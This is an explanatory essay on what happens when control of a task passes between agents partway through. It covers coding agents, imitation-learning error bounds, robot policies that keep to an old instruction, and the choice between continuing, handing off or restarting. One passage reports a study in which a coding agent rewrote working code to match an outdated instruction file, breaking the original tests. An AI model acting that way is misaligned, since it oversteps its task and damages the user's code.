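# Taking over mid-task: inherited states and compounding error when control changes hands

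## What does an agent inherit when it takes over partway through a task?

A handoff is a transfer of control from one agent to another before the task is over. For example, a driver takes the wheel back from an automated car, a night crew relieves a day crew, a person corrects a robot halfway through a grasp, or one language model continues what another began. In each case, the agent taking over starts from a situation that the previous agent produced.

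In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) stopped a coding agent (a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands) partway through fixing a bug involving inherited class attributes in Sphinx, a program that builds documentation from source code. They froze the files with the partial fix in place and gave them, along with the original bug report, to a second agent running the same model. They did this four times, varying only what the second agent could learn about the first one's work: nothing, the complete log, a free-form summary, or a short form with fixed fields. Only the run with the form produced a working repair. The form told the second agent what the bug was, which test mattered, and where the partial fix was still in doubt. On a bug in the testing tool pytest, however, the log and the summary led to a repair and the form did not, because it left unclear whether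 the tests had passed. Two cases are too few to establish which kind of note is best, but they show that the same files can be a good or a poor starting point depending on what comes with them.

The first agent is the predecessor, A, and the second is the successor, B. The record is the information B receives about earlier steps, in a log, summary or form. B's inherited state is everything it starts from, both the files and the record.

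### States, policies and costs

The mathematics of handoffs comes from the theory of sequential decisions, which divides a task into steps. At each step the task is in a state, s, which consists of everything that affects what can happen next. For the repair, that includes the contents of every file. The agent takes an action, a, such as editing a line or running a test, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that an agent following it takes action a in state s. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on, and the horizon, T, is the maximum number of steps.

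Textbooks usually score a run by the rewards it collects, and *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions in that form. Costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, suit a subject that is mostly about errors. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) uses C(s, a) for the expected immediate cost of taking action a in state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a wrong edit costs 1 and anything else costs 0, the total cost of a run is its number of wrong edits.

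Now let A do the same task many times and count how often each state turns up at step t. Those frequencies are A's state distribution at that step, dᴬₜ(s). A's expected total cost adds up the cost of each step over the states A actually reaches:

J(A) = E[C(s₁, a₁) + C(s₂, a₂) + … up to step T], with A acting throughout.

The cost-to-go is the part of such a sum that still lies ahead. Vᴮ(s) is the expected total cost from state s to the end of the task if B stays in control. (The state has to include the number of steps left, since a fault with two steps to go costs less than the same fault with fifty.) If A acts for the first k − 1 steps and B finishes, the expected total is

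J(A, then B from step k) = A's expected cost over steps 1 to k − 1 + Σₛ dᴬₖ(s) · Vᴮ(s).

Ross and colleagues use this construction, one policy followed by another, in one of their proofs. Most of what matters about handoffs is in the last term, which averages B's cost-to-go over the states A might leave, weighted by how likely A is to leave each one. Suppose four steps remain. From a clean state, B errs on one step in ten, so its cost-to-go is 0.4. From a state with a hidden fault, it errs on every second step, so its cost-to-go is 2. If A leaves a clean state three times out of four, the expected remaining cost is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.8. That is double B's cost if A always left a clean state, although B's policy is the same in both cases.

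Control can also change hands more than once. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, model a rule that picks which agent acts at every step. They penalize each step of an agent's time, and also each switch, because taking or giving up control is mentally demanding for a person. For simplicity, they assume that switching does not change the agents' policies. The formula above needs the same assumption, that B acts in state s just as it would have if it had reached s by itself. This assumption can fail, as in the Sphinx case, because an agent that had made the partial fix would remember making it, and the newcomer does not. The formula holds only if "state" includes what the successor knows as well as the condition of the files.

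### The world and the record

The inherited state consists of the working tree (the edited files on disk) and the trajectory that the earlier model produced. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), which studies switches between cheaper and stronger coding models, gives them separate symbols. An experimenter can vary one while holding the other fixed, for example by keeping the files the same and giving the successor the whole trajectory, a summary, or neither. A full trajectory also brings things the successor would not have produced itself, including mistakes.

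The record matters because agents rarely see the whole state. Wibowo and colleagues write p(o | s) for the probability that an agent in state s receives observation o, and they note that the agent can combine this observation with information retained from earlier steps. After a handoff, the successor lacks that retained information. If the predecessor changed a line because a test failed, a successor with only the files sees the changed line but not the failed test. It has to guess the reason for the change or redo the work, and KC and Budathoki call this extra work of rediscovery "handoff debt".

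A successor that has to guess what was done before it took over can go wrong even when the files it inherits already pass the tests. This was the case at 61 of the 181 interruption points in the main study, where the successor only had to leave the repair intact. Mistral's Devstral model did so in 77% of runs when it had only the files and in 95% when it also had the log. The model and the files were the same in both conditions, so the missing log accounts for the difference, apart from chance variation between runs.

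A record can also be false. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports tests of two coding agents on projects whose AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for such agents, no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote existing code to fit the outdated file. When the experimenters restored the projects' original tests, those tests failed in 17 of the 20. Anthropic's Claude Code never rewrote existing code in this way. The case slightly blurs the line between world and record, since an instruction file sits on disk among the code, as do comments and leftover scratch files. Something counts as a record if the successor reads it to learn about earlier work, and it can be out of date even when the program runs correctly.

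### Bad, unfamiliar and opaque states

The state a successor inherits can be difficult because it is bad, unfamiliar, or opaque. These problems need largely different remedies, so when a successor does poorly, it helps to identify which ones it faced.

A state is bad if every agent would do poorly from it, meaning that even the lowest cost-to-go any policy could achieve from that state is high. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, a dead-end, in which a patient in intensive care will die whatever treatments follow. If death costs 1 and survival 0, the cost-to-go there is 1 under every policy, so replacing the doctor changes nothing. The paper also defines the opposite, a rescue state, from which a good outcome is reachable with certainty if the right treatment is chosen at every step.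 A successor that chooses the wrong treatment can still lose the patient, so a poor outcome after a handoff does not prove that the inherited state was bad. In practice, it is hard to tell whether the inherited state or the successor's choices led to a poor outcome. Fatemi and colleagues had to estimate which patients were in dead-ends from hospital records, which cannot show what would have happened under treatments that doctors did not give.

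A state is unfamiliar if the successor has seldom or never met it in training. Wibowo and colleagues class a change in where runs begin as a shift in the initial-state distribution. A handoff is much like that for B, because the run starts somewhere new but the rules of the world are the same. Unfamiliar states are often harmless. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested a simulated robot arm that had learned from demonstrations to push two blocks into boxes of matching colour. It succeeded in 89% of runs with the usual blocks and box positions, and still succeeded in 57% with blocks of new dimensions and boxes in new places. Novelty probably caused some of the drop, though some may come from block sizes that would be awkward for any policy. Novelty alone is therefore a poor sign of failure. One detector in their comparison,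 which measured only how far the robot's observations lay from familiar ones, flagged about three-quarters of the successful runs across five tasks as failures.

A state is opaque if the successor lacks information it needs in order to act well, so that situations calling for different actions look the same to it. On the evening of 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, lost one of its two pumps for condensate, a liquid that was mostly propane. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) explains that starting the other one, pump A, seemed reasonable because the operators knew it was down for maintenance that had not begun. They would not have known that workers had removed the pump's pressure relief valve under a separate permit and almost certainly put a blank flange in its place. The valve was one floor above the pumps, and the suspended permits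 were in the safety office, where staff filed them by trade, not location. According to *Remembering Piper Alpha* (CCPS, 2013), a bulletin from an American centre for chemical industry safety, the conversation at shift change covered the pump but not the valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve. The operators apparently started the pump. Condensate leaked from the blank flange and exploded, and 167 people died.

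Most of the physical evidence sank, so this is only the account that the public inquiry found most likely. If it is right, the difficulty came from one missing fact. The state was neither bad nor unfamiliar in any way that mattered, and leaving pump A off until the valve was back required no rare skill. More practice at starting pumps would not have supplied the fact, just as a complete log does not help a patient in a dead-end. Research on learning agents has paid less attention to this kind of difficulty. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for comparison tested a change in what the agent can observe.

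Many real handoffs involve all of these. A half-finished code repair may contain a fault that would take anyone a lot of work to remove, use a style the successor has rarely seen, and include no note of what the previous agent tried.

### One decision or a sequence

Some transfers of control avoid most of this. Suppose a program screens chest X-rays and sends the ones it is unsure about to a radiologist. The program doesn't change the image, and the radiologist's reading doesn't affect the next patient's image. One can decide who should read each image by comparing the program's expected error with the radiologist's, plus a penalty for using the radiologist's time. Research on "learning to defer", which trains models to pass some decisions to people, developed around such cases. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues noted in 2020 that it had typically dealt with supervised learning, where a model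 makes separate predictions and does not steer a process.

A course of treatment is different because each week of it changes the patient whom the clinician eventually receives. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, imagine an algorithm that recommends staying on pills where a clinician would switch to an injection. A rule that looks only at the immediate outcome, which they call myopic, may wait until the harm is irreversible, while a rule that defers too readily wears out the clinician. Their method compares handing over now with handing over one step later. It hands over now if waiting is likely enough to raise the expected total penalty by more than the penalty for involving the clinician. Both options have to account for later handoffs, which also affect how the patient fares. The comparison has to be made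 state by state because they don't assume that the clinician is the better choice in every state.

Most statistical learning theory assumes that cases arrive independently from one fixed distribution. The X-rays come close to meeting that assumption. In a sequence, as Ross and colleagues point out, an agent's actions influence its own later inputs, and after a handoff they influence the next agent's. A radiologist who is more accurate than the program on the images it sends over will reduce the number of errors. We can't make the same inference about the repair or the treatment. B may do the whole task better than A when each works alone, but still have a high cost-to-go from the states in which A leaves the task. A generally weaker B may have a low cost-to-go if A has already done the hard part. When does changing the agent lower total error rather than raise it?

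## Why does the successor meet states it never trained on?

An agent learns to handle the states it meets in training, and a predecessor that works differently will leave it in others. Researchers first worked out the effect of such unfamiliar states in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. When the policy runs by itself, its first mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited. It has no expert action to copy there, so further mistakes become more likely, a problem called compounding error.

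### From one mistake to T²ε

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the extra cost that grows with the square of the number of steps. Ross and colleagues write it as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Here π* is the expert's policy, and ε is how often the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short argument for the square. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and that after its first error it is completely lost and pays the full cost of 1 at every step. For the first error to fall at step t, the learner must get t − 1 steps right and the next one wrong, which has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). It then pays for steps t to T, a cost of T − t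 + 1. The expected extra cost is

ε · T + ε(1 − ε) · (T − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1) · 1.

There are T terms, and none is larger than εT, so the total is at most T²ε.

Take T = 100 and ε = 0.001. The ceiling is 10, and the sum itself comes to 4.9. If each mistake cost 1 and had no further effect, the expected cost would be Tε, or 0.1. So a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time can do about fifty times worse than that figure suggests. (The ceiling is double the sum because ε is an average over steps. A learner that errs with probability 0.1 on the first step and never again on the expert's path has the same ε, and its expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10.)

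Assuming that an agent never recovers from a mistake is pessimistic. How close a real agent comes to this depends on how much one wrong action adds to the cost-to-go, which is called the recoverability constant. The bound is tight for some problems, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's own example, behaviour cloning would copy the expert perfectly after a single demonstration. They then prove that for any learner, with |S| states and N demonstrations, there is some problem on which the extra cost is at least of order |S|T²/N, even if the learner can question the expert while it practises. In a state that never came up, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where its own actions would lead.

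### B's states and A's states

A cloned policy that runs a task from the start reaches states it never trained on only after it makes a mistake. After a handoff, it may start in such a state because its predecessor made a mistake.

B trained or practised on the states that B's own behaviour produces, with distribution dᴮ. At a handoff at step k it receives a state drawn from dᴬₖ. Write e(s) for the probability that B errs in state s. B's test results reflect the average of e(s) over B's states, but its error rate on taking over is

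Σₛ dᴬₖ(s) · e(s).

If A leaves no state more than w times as often as B would reach it by the same step, B's error rate at that step after a handover is at most w times its usual rate. But w can be very large, and if A leaves states that B never reaches, B's test results put no limit on its error rate after a handover. Suppose B gets into a certain kind of messy state once in 1,000 runs and errs half the time when it does. That adds 0.0005 to its measured error rate, which is too little to notice. If A leaves B in the same kind of state in one run out of ten, it adds 0.05.

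The lost-for-good argument changes in the same way. Suppose A hands over with 50 steps left, and one handoff in ten leaves B lost from the start. Averaged over all handoffs, this adds 0.1 × 50 = 5 lost steps. B's own slips in the other nine, at ε = 0.001 per step, add about 1.1. Eliminating B's slips on its usual states would remove the 1.1 but leave the 5.

A skilled successor can be less prepared to take over than a less skilled one, because it seldom makes mistakes and so gets little practice recovering from them. How it learned probably matters too. An agent that learned by trial and error went through many bad states, while one that copied polished demonstrations may have seen none.

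Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open-weight language models by cutting off a model's reasoning on a question it could solve, inserting the start of its reasoning on a different question, and letting it continue. The comparison used maths questions that all 15 models solved every time when left alone. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of them at maths with an average benchmark score of 82.6%, recovered and gave the right answer only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model that scored 59.9%, recovered 98.4% of the time.

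I would not read this as a rule that weaker models recover better, and neither do the rest of the results.

Skill on the benchmarks did not predict recovery. Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly as good as the leader at 81.1%, recovered from off-topic passages 87.8% of the time, while the weakest model on the benchmarks recovered 60.6% of the time. The worst recovery rate, 29.3%, came from LIMO-32B, whose developers fine-tuned it on only 817 selected examples. That fits the idea that narrow, polished training leaves gaps, although an off-topic passage is a cruder disturbance than a predecessor's plausible mistake.

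### When the horizon stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the dependence on T can disappear. Their result concerns training with the log loss, which penalizes a policy by log(1/π(a | s)), where a is the expert's action. Language models train in this way. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to the set Π of policies that the learner can represent, then with probability at least 1 − δ the extra cost after n demonstrations is at most

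8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

R is the range of the total cost of a run, and |Π| is the number of policies in the set. T does not appear explicitly, but R and |Π| can depend on it. R grows with T if every step can have a cost of up to 1. The log of |Π| grows with T if the learner has separate parameters for each step, but most modern systems use one network for all steps. An expert that acts partly at random also makes learning harder. The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed accuracy grows in the worst case.

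| | Deterministic expert, shared parameters | Deterministic expert, separate parameters | Random expert, shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost bounded whatever T is | no growth | T | no growth |
| Cost of up to 1 at every step | T | T² | T² |

The proof is about whole runs. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they pass through the same states, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. Disagreeing can make a run worse by at most R, so on average the learner does worse than the expert by at most R times that chance. The older analysis bounded this chance by multiplying the error rate per step by T. Foster and colleagues bound it directly, and when the learner is trained with log loss, it falls with more demonstrations, however long the runs are.

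In the worked example, the chance of an error somewhere in 100 steps is 0.095, and multiplying by R = 100 gives 9.5. A policy that actually errs at that rate is no safer than before. The theorem changes how much data it takes to lower the rate.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a successor. The argument holds only if both policies start from the same states and follow the same path until they first choose different actions. B starts where A stopped, so even if B matches its expert almost perfectly when it starts at step 1, the guarantee doesn't apply when B takes over at step k.

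*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) narrows the result further with a theoretical analysis of a demonstrator that follows a good policy but, with probability η at each step, draws its action from a source of noise instead. To match the good policy from recordings alone, a learner needs a number of demonstrations that grows as (1 − η)^−(T+2). At T = 100, that factor is about 2.8 for 1% noise and 46,000 for 10%. If the learner can ask the same noisy demonstrator what to do in the states it reaches itself, a number that grows with T² is enough. These results assume that the learner can represent the good policy and knows the level and kind of noise.

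Foster and colleagues' assumption that the learner can represent the expert often fails too, as when a small language model copies a large one. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that, in such cases, training with the log loss can multiply the unavoidable error by a factor that grows with the horizon.

### Continuous actions

A robot's actions are positions, angles and forces, which a learner can approximate but not match exactly. The chance of at least one disagreement in a run is therefore practically 1, which makes the bound useless.

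Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that compounding can be much worse when actions are continuous. In their main result, the learner's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor exponential in T on some problems. This happens even though the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially fast. The result applies to learners whose policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has no randomness beyond noise that is the same in every state.

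The proof gives the learner two candidate systems and too little data to tell them apart. Each system has an expert whose corrections stabilize it but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly. A learner that imitates well destabilizes one of the systems, and small errors there grow exponentially. In a simulation of such a system, random actions did worse than the learned policies at first but better later, because the errors from random actions did not accumulate.

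If the system itself can be unstable, the error of any method that learns only from recordings grows exponentially in the worst case. But plain behaviour cloning works if the expert keeps the system stable and the recorded runs are spread widely enough around its usual path.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) proves that two common practices prevent errors from compounding exponentially, each under different conditions. In action chunking, the policy predicts a series of actions and carries them out without looking again. This works if the chunks are long enough and the system is stable without feedback. In noise injection, the experimenter adds random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so the recordings show how the expert corrects small deviations. This works even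 if the system is unstable without feedback, provided that the expert's corrections keep it stable. Noise injection prepares a learner for states near the expert's path, but a predecessor may leave a state far from that path.

Action chunking is commonly thought to help by reducing the number of decisions, which shortens the task. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, using a policy that makes a new decision at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. For smooth, deterministic systems, they show that an ordinary policy's error can grow as 2^T over T steps. Chunks of k steps reduce the bound to (k + 1)^(T/k), and so does a delay of k steps. The benefit therefore comes from using older observations, made before the robot had drifted as far. On a set of 90 simulated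 tasks, the ordinary policy succeeded 68.9% of the time, compared with 89.2% with chunks and 94.0% with a delay. On a difficult task of hanging up a tool, the figures were 28.0%, 75.2% and 51.6%, so delay doesn't explain all of chunking's benefit. A successor that takes over mid-task has no earlier, less drifted part of its own run from which to take observations.

It is also unclear how often real tasks meet the stability condition. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) added a small error to one action in 12 simulated manipulation tasks and measured whether the deviation grew or shrank over the next 8 to 24 steps. In most states, the result was unclear. In the rest, the deviation grew more often than it shrank when the robot continued without new observations, and letting the policy replan rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. The added errors were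 about the size that the policies typically make, and the deviation a predecessor leaves behind could easily be larger.

### Robots that carry on with the old task

Changing a robot's instruction partway through a task is close to a direct test of a handoff. *DERAIL* (2026) tested this with five policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. When the instruction changed, the experimenters threw away any actions the policy had planned but not yet carried out and cleared its stored context, so whatever still pulled it towards the old task had to come from the current situation.

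One benchmark, LIBERO-Goal-Switch, uses ten tasks in a single simulated scene, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet or turning on a stove. The robot starts one task and has to switch to another after 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps. The benchmark tests all 90 ordered pairs of tasks at each of these points. The other, CALVIN-Custom-Switch, is even closer to a handoff because the policy never controls the first part. The experimenters moved the arm partway along a scripted path to one object, saved that state, and started the policy there with an instruction about a different object. The policies had trained on 200 demonstrations of the four tasks, with no switches. Each stage had 240 episodes. The table shows how often the policies completed the new task.

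| Policy | LIBERO, step 10 | LIBERO, step 25 | CALVIN, early | CALVIN, middle | CALVIN, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 13.3% | 22.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 34.4% | 23.3% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 58.9% | 25.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

The same policies could succeed from many of these states with a small correction to their actions. The study's remedy, which needs no retraining, computes the actions the policy would take under the instructions for nearby competing tasks and pushes its actual action away from them. From the same saved states in the middle stage, this raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8% to 54.6%. In the late stage the rate reached only 14.2%, so some of those states may have been hard for any policy.

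According to the study, a gripper close to an object in ordinary demonstrations nearly always goes on to grasp it. The policy has been trained on the scene and on the instruction, but hardly ever on that scene with an instruction to do something else, so it continues the movement that usually follows. The study calls this "trajectory hijacking".

Several experiments with OpenVLA-OFT support this. When the experimenters changed the instruction to "remain still" as the arm approached a bowl, the arm still lifted the bowl in all 20 trials. It did so in 17 of 20 when they masked everything in the images except the robot and the bowl. When they froze the camera images at the start of the run, so that the gripper never appeared to get closer, the arm never lifted the bowl. In another test, they trained the policy on 100 examples of staying still, then told it to stay still in the middle of other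 tasks. Over the next 100 steps the gripper travelled 41 cm on average, and in all 50 runs it ended at least 10 cm from where it had been when the instruction was given.

The problem also appears outside simulation. A real arm running π0 had to switch between picking up a red block and a blue one. It succeeded in 14 of 40 trials when the instruction changed at step 20, and in 8 of 40 when it changed at step 30.

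In a minority of failures, the robot completes a task that nobody is now asking for, which is the plainest form of hijacking. In a version of the CALVIN test where the policies carried out the first part themselves, these cases made up 15% to 18% of failures for OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, about 1% for Fast-WAM and about 3% for LingBot-VA. For π0, the share rose from zero after the earliest switches to 31% after the latest. In the remaining failures, the robot completed none of the tasks, and some of those runs may resemble the lost learner in the T²ε argument more than a robot competently doing the wrong task.

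## When does a handoff raise total error?

A handoff raises total error when the successor's cost-to-go is higher than the predecessor's in the states where the handoff happens. A successor can do badly after a handoff and still have been the right choice, because the predecessor might have done even worse from the same state.

### The handoff identity

With a handoff at step k, the expected total is A's cost so far plus B's average cost-to-go from the states A leaves. If A carries on instead, Vᴬ(s) replaces Vᴮ(s). Subtracting the second total from the first gives

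J(A, then B from step k) − J(A) = Σₛ dᴬₖ(s) · [Vᴮ(s) − Vᴬ(s)].

The handoff raises total error when the right-hand side is positive. A's error before the handoff cancels, so it doesn't affect the decision. Any error the switch itself causes is added to the right-hand side.

Tests of B on whole tasks measure only the case k = 1, so they don't show whether B should take over at step 6. Deciding that in advance would require knowing something much stronger, that B has a lower cost-to-go than A in every state A might leave. If so, no handoff to B can raise the expected total error, whenever it happens. Anyone who believes that a better agent can only help is assuming this condition holds.

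### A ten-step example

A task has ten steps and starts in a familiar region, F. After each step in F, the agent has some chance of slipping into an unfamiliar region, U, which no agent can leave. The total error is the number of errors made during the task.

| | Errors per step in F | Errors per step in U | Chance per step of slipping from F to U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
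| Machine | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The human is better in both respects in F, but the machine is better in U, perhaps because its own errors have so often put it there.

Working alone, the human spends an average of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹ = 9.56 steps in F and 0.44 in U, and so makes 0.02 × 9.56 + 0.30 × 0.44 = 0.32 expected errors. The machine slips from F to U far more often, so it spends an average of only 6.51 steps in F and 3.49 in U. Over a whole task, it makes 0.05 × 6.51 + 0.20 × 3.49 = 1.02 expected errors, about three times as many as the human.

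Now suppose the machine starts and calls the human when it enters U, where the machine makes most of its errors. The time spent in each region stays the same, because the machine still handles F and neither agent gets out of U. But the human handles the 3.49 steps in U at an error rate of 0.30, compared with the machine's 0.20. The total rises by a third, to 0.326 + 1.046 = 1.37, even though the human is the better agent.

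A handoff at a fixed time does better, because it also transfers runs that are still in F. If the human takes over after step 2, the machine makes an average of 0.115 errors in its two steps. The run is then in F with probability 0.81, where the human makes an average of 0.237 more errors, or in U with probability 0.19, where the human averages 8 × 0.30 = 2.4. The expected total is 0.115 + 0.81 × 0.237 + 0.19 × 2.4 = 0.76. If the human takes over after step 5, the total is 0.386 + 0.59 × 0.128 + 0.41 × 1.5 = 1.08, slightly worse than leaving the machine alone.

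The identity shows why the answer changes between those two points. For each handoff time, the table gives the change in expected errors for a run in F, for a run in U, and on average over both.

| Human takes over | Runs already in U | Change if in F | Change if in U | Average change | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| after step 2 | 19% | −0.51 | +0.80 | −0.26 | 0.76 |
| after step 4 | 34% | −0.34 | +0.60 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
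| after step 5 | 41% | −0.26 | +0.50 | +0.05 | 1.08 |
| after step 7 | 52% | −0.13 | +0.30 | +0.10 | 1.12 |

As the task goes on, more runs are in U, where the handoff hurts, and the runs in F have less to gain from it. Step 4 is the last step where the handoff helps, and the benefit there is very small.

The best handoff here goes the other way, from human to machine on entry to U. The total is then 0.02 × 9.56 + 0.20 × 0.44 = 0.28 errors, fewer than the human makes alone. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues compute such rules by working backwards from the last step, picking in each state the agent with the lowest expected penalty from there on, including penalties for time and switching. If a switch counted as 0.3 errors, the machine should take over in U only when more than three steps remain, since it saves 0.1 errors a step.

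A lower human error rate in U is one change that could make a late takeover by the human help. If the human takes over on entry to U, that rate would have to be below the machine's 0.20. If the human takes over after step 5, a rate below about 0.275 would be enough, because the runs still in F contribute a gain.

Suppose instead that the human, unlike the machine, can bring the task back from U to F, and then stays in charge. With a 20% chance of getting back at each step, taking over on entry to U leads to an average of 0.98 errors, just under the machine's 1.02. With a 50% chance, the average falls to 0.72, even though the human still errs on 30% of steps in U. The break-even chance is about 17%. Even at 50%, a takeover with only one or two steps left adds errors, because the human's higher error rate applies at once and too few steps remain for a return to F to make up for it.

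### What one wrong action costs the next agent

The chance of getting back from U is an instance of recoverability, which Ross and colleagues turned into a bound. The T²ε bound counts a learner's mistakes in the states the expert visits. Their theorem counts mistakes in the states the learner itself reaches, so ε is now the learner's rate of disagreement with the expert there, averaged over the T steps. The bound is

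J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The recoverability constant, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost from that point on if the expert makes every later decision.

The proof moves the handoff one step at a time. The learner acts for t steps and the expert finishes, so t = 0 is the expert alone and t = T is the learner alone. Moving from t − 1 to t replaces the expert with the learner at step t only. The learner still acts at every earlier step, and the expert at every later one. This change raises the cost by at most u if the two would have chosen different actions at step t, and otherwise leaves it the same. The difference between the learner's total cost and the expert's is the sum of T such changes. Since the expected number of disagreements is Tε, the sum is at most uTε.

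Stopping the chain early gives a bound for a real handoff. If A acts for k − 1 steps and B finishes, the total error exceeds what B would have accumulated over the whole task by at most u times the expected number of A's actions that differ from what B would have done. The bound compares the handoff with B doing everything, so determining whether the handoff beats leaving A in charge still requires the identity.

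The limit on the extra cost grows in proportion to u. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.1 if u = 1 and at most 0.5 if u = 5. If one wrong action can spoil the entire task, u is 100 and the limit is 10, which is T²ε again. According to Ross and colleagues, u stays constant as tasks get longer if the expert returns, within a few steps of a mistake, to roughly the states it would have been in anyway. In the example, when nobody can leave U, a slip with 9 steps left adds 2.4 errors to the human's cost-to-go, and a slip with 99 steps left would add nearly 18. If the human has an even chance of leaving U at each step, a slip adds at most 0.55 errors, however long the task.

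*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) compares three small tasks in which every state but one carries a penalty of 1 per step. The tasks differ in whether the expert can return to the penalty-free state in one step, in k steps, or not at all. The table shows how the extra penalty can grow for plain behaviour cloning and for DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches during practice.

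| Expert's recovery | DAgger | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| in one step | Tε | T²ε |
| in k steps | kTε | T²ε |
| never | T²ε | T²ε |

Cloning can reach T²ε even where one correct action would fully correct a mistake, because the cloned policy may never have learned that action. A small u therefore describes the task and the agent that takes over, and doesn't limit the error if the agent that made the mistake stays in charge. In the bottom row, only making fewer mistakes helps. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) similarly shows that where recovery takes a number of steps proportional to T, a mistake that the learner makes with probability κ in just one state can add on the order of κT² to total error. Keeping the added error to order κT would mean cutting that probability to about κ/T.

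Ross and colleagues take the maximum in u only over states the learner can reach, whereas Foster and colleagues take it over all states. The narrower version is more useful for a handoff, since a disastrous state that A never reaches should not count against the handoff. The theorem also requires A's mistakes to be measured in the states A itself reaches. Spencer and colleagues show that if mistakes are measured only in the expert's states, and the learner reaches no state more than w times as often as the expert does, the limit becomes wuTε or T²ε, whichever is smaller.

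The wrong choice of cost can easily make u look small. If the cost is simply disagreement with the expert, Ross and colleagues point out, u is at most 1. An expert never disagrees with itself, so the count of disagreements stops rising once it takes over, even if the task is beyond saving. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) criticize a similar problem in some definitions of success for learning agents, which compare the agent with a reference policy only in the states the agent reached. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). An agent that ends up in Hell scores perfectly under such a definition, since no policy could do better from then on. Their own definition starts the agent and its mentor in the same state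 and lets each follow its own path, so the agent's score includes the loss from going to Hell. Similarly, scoring B against the best possible play from the inherited state is a fair test of B, but it leaves out what A did to the task.

### Undoing the work and starting again

Continuing and handing over both accept the current state. Sometimes B can throw away A's work and begin afresh. Let K(s) be the cost of getting from state s back to the starting point, including the delay. Restarting with B is the best of the three options when

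K(s) + J(B) < Vᴬ(s) and K(s) + J(B) < Vᴮ(s).

In the ten-step example, if someone can reset the task and allow ten new steps, the human would make an average of 0.32 errors in a fresh run. In U with seven steps left, the machine would make 1.4 more errors and the human 2.1, so restarting is better if the reset itself counts as less than about 1.08 errors. With one step left, the machine would make only 0.2 more, so restarting is worse even if the reset counts as zero. Restarting is also worse from F, because the human would make fewer errors by finishing the task than by redoing all of it.

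Time and money already spent are the same under every option, so they don't affect the comparison. Errors already made count in favor of restarting if discarding the work also removes them, as it does with faulty code, but not if they have already done their harm.

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Router*, use a rule of this kind for coding agents. A cheap model works on a problem for a few turns, and a second, trained model reads the partial log and estimates the chance that the cheap model will succeed. The cheap model continues if

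(its estimated chance of success) − λ · (its remaining cost) ≥ (the strong model's chance) − λ · (the strong model's full cost),

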